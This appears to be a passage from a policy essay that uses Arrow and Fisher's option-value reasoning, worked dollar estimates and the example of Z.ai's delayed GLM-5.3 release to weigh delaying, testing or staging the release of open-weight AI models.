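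Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the value of being able to decide later in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area. If building destroys the area permanently and people may later learn how valuable it was, building now is justified only if its expected benefit exceeds that of preservation by some margin, even for someone with no aversion to risk. The margin reflects the chance that new information would have changed the decision.

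If open models bring benefits of $25 billion a year, a six-month delay also gives up $12.5 billion of them. If open weights cause the whole 0.9-point rise in annual risk, the delay avoids about $98 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of about $86 billion. If they cause a tenth of the rise, the delay avoids only about $10 billion of expected harm, for a net loss of nearly $3 billion.

These figures leave out anything the developer might learn. Suppose it believes that open weights probably cause a tenth of the rise but might cause all of it, and that six months of testing would reveal which. Suppose also that the model's benefits and dangers will both disappear in three years. The developer can publish now, or wait and publish only if the tests point to the smaller risk.

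| Chance that open weights cause the whole rise | Publish now | Test for six months, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$15.4 billion | +$13.3 billion |
| 2% | +$5.3 billion | +$13.0 billion |
| 5% | −$10.6 billion | +$12.6 billion |

The middle row illustrates Arrow and Fisher's argument. Publishing immediately does more good than harm on average, yet waiting is worth $7.7 billion more. If the tests revealed nothing and the developer published anyway, waiting would lose about $0.9 billion. Even if the tests detected the larger risk only half the time, waiting would be worth $8.7 billion, well above the value of publishing now. Waiting stops being worthwhile only when the chance of the larger risk falls below about 0.5%.

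How realistic this is depends on what anyone could learn in six months. Watching for attacks would be useless, since even 20 years without one would be little evidence about a risk this small. A laboratory trial is more promising. The 2025 trial lasted eight weeks, so researchers could repeat it with the new model, although they would not learn from it how many people want to start an epidemic. They could also test how much existing open models help, and how often DNA screening and the safeguards on closed models fail, which would narrow the estimate of how much of the risk comes from openness.

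Delaying a release is useful only if defences improve or people learn more about its likely effects in the meantime. Otherwise, a release that would be harmful now will still be harmful in six months, so the developer should withhold the weights indefinitely, while delaying a beneficial release would deprive the public of six months of benefits. A country that uses the delay to introduce DNA screening or stockpile protective equipment will face a lower risk once the weights are released.

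A rival can also make delay pointless by publishing an equivalent model. If that happens on the first day, waiting avoids no harm and deprives the public of little, though the developer may lose users. If it happens after three months, the lost benefit and the avoided harm are both half what they would have been had no rival published. The lead among open developers can be very short. For example, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 on a hacking test within about a month. A delay that every leading developer observes is therefore worth much more than one developer's delay.

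The best argument against waiting for more evidence is that the wait can go on indefinitely. More useful evidence is always expected, so a cautious regulator can use it to justify another delay every six months. Delay also has irreversible effects, because a researcher who abandons a project or a company that closes may not come back. Some evidence about benefits and misuse appears only once people can use a model freely. A developer can limit the risk of indefinite delay by setting out beforehand which tests it will run, what results would lead it to release the model, and when it will decide.

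### Delayed and staged release in practice

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the clearest recent example of a deliberate delay, though the danger was hacking, not biology. The company held back the weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners tiered access, according to Axios. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia later wrote its risk framework jointly with Z.ai. Z.ai also launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

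Two weeks can help if defenders can repair software in that time. But the best outside evidence, the September assessments by the US government and Anthropic, came too late to influence the release. If Z.ai had given both groups private access and waited another month, it would have known how easily Anthropic's testers could get past the model's safeguards before releasing it.

A two-week delay would do far less against a biological danger, because it would be too short for a laboratory trial or any real progress on vaccines. On the figures above, it would cost about $1 billion and avoid $7.6 billion of expected harm if open weights caused the whole rise, or $0.8 billion if they caused a tenth of it.

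*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. With registration, a developer can reverse its decision to grant access as long as the weights stay private, but researchers who need the weights never get them.

A developer can also release a model in stages. It might begin with a closed service, then admit vetted researchers and auditors, then let approved users download the model, and publish the weights only if no serious problem emerges. Tse and colleagues recommend gradual or restricted access for models in a "yellow zone," where the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions. Models in the green zone can go straight to full release, while developers should suspend the release of models in the red zone. If a published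 model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining option is to strengthen society's defences.

Releasing a model in stages reduces the benefits lost by waiting, because some people benefit at each stage while the developer continues to learn. But not every stage can be reversed. A developer can shut down a hosted service or end a researcher's supervised access, but once approved users have downloaded the weights, a single leak makes them public permanently, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. If a model might be dangerous, the developer should therefore finish the important tests before letting anyone outside its control have a copy.
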